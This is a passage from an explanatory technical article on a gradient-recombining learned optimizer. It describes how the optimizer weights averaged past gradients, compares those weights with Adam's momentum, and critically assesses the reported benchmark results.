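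A learned optimizer can also be partly readable by design. The clearest example is the gradient-recombining optimizer from Choi and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university. Its network of 37,389 weights chooses the coefficients as follows:

1. The latest gradient enters the first slot. Older gradients move on to later slots, which average up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of them. Six slots cover 63 steps, and 17 cover 131,071.
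2. For each slot, the program computes summary statistics for a group of up to 256 parameters, such as the size of the averaged gradient, the size of the parameters, and how well the two line up. It adds a histogram of their values.
3. A small transformer compares the slots and gives each a share of the total, along with one common factor, the gain, that scales the whole step.

Suppose three slots hold averages of 0.04, 2 and 4 for one parameter, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a gain of 1. The parameter falls by $0.02 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.42$. The latest gradient, in the first slot, has the largest share but contributes only 1.4% of the step. Choi and colleagues therefore plot both the shares and the contributions.

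The shares can be compared with Adam's because Adam's momentum is also a weighted sum of past gradients. With the usual coefficient of 0.9 and full slots, its shares would always be:

| Slot | Gradients, counting back from the latest | Share in Adam's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 10% |
| 2 | 2nd and 3rd | 17% |
| 3 | 4th to 7th | 25% |
| 4 | 8th to 15th | 27% |
| 5 | 16th to 31st | 17% |
| 6 | 32nd to 63rd | 4% |

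Adam then rescales each parameter separately. The learned rule can't do this because it uses the same shares and gain for every parameter in a group, so for the comparison the researchers looked for the shares that brought its update closest in direction to Adam's actual update.

They trained a small network to classify scientific papers in a citation graph. The learned optimizer trained the network for the first 32 steps, while they calculated what Adam's running averages would have been on the same gradients. At step 33, they switched one copy of the network to Adam. The learned shares at that step differed from the ones that best matched Adam, and they kept changing between steps 24 and 55, so the optimizer had not simply learned a fixed momentum. After 500 steps, the training loss was 0.25 with the learned optimizer and 0.30 with Adam.

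At the switch, both rules had the same parameters and the same past gradients, so the difference in their updates came from the rules. Comparisons between separate training runs can't establish this. But the main plot covers one group of 64 parameters in one run. Two other groups, a block of weights and a set of three biases, had quite different patterns.

### How strong are the results?

The earlier comparisons on language models and graphs used default settings for every baseline, as did a test on a small vision transformer. In the vision transformer test, the learned optimizer reached a final accuracy of 31.7%, compared with 28.0% for Adam and 31.2% for SGD with momentum. At the point of lowest validation loss, SGD with momentum was more accurate, at 32.5% compared with 31.1% for the learned optimizer. When the learned optimizer updated all the parameters of the two language models, including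 the embeddings and output layer, its loss was higher than Adam's on both BERT (3.889 compared with 3.815) and GPT (4.299 compared with 4.268).

The design makes it possible to work out what the default settings mean here. The gain is

$$2\,\sigma\big(z_0 + 0.5 \tanh q\big)$$

where $q$ comes from the transformer and $z_0$ is a learned constant. The gain is 1 when meta-training begins. Meta-training then consists of only 64 updates by Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, so $z_0$ can hardly move by more than about 0.06. The gain should therefore stay roughly between 0.7 and 1.3.

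If a gradient stays constant, the learned optimizer moves a parameter by about 1 times the gradient, compared with 0.01 times for SGD at its default rate of 0.01 and 0.1 times for default momentum. The learned optimizer's lead over these two baselines may come largely from longer steps, so testing momentum with a higher learning rate would be useful. A version with fixed, equal shares would also be a useful control, since 64 small updates leave all the network's weights fairly close to their random starting values.

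Because the gain is limited, the steps also grow with the gradients. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 would leave Adam's steps the same, but it would make this optimizer's steps hundreds of times longer, and training would probably diverge.

It is still unclear why the network produces particular shares. It computes them from 118 numbers per slot, many of which overlap because the histogram and the statistics describe the same gradients. Fitting a formula to the shares would run into the same trouble that Goldie and colleagues had with only 20 inputs. It would be more promising to change one property of the stored gradients, such as how well they line up with the parameters, and measure how the shares change.
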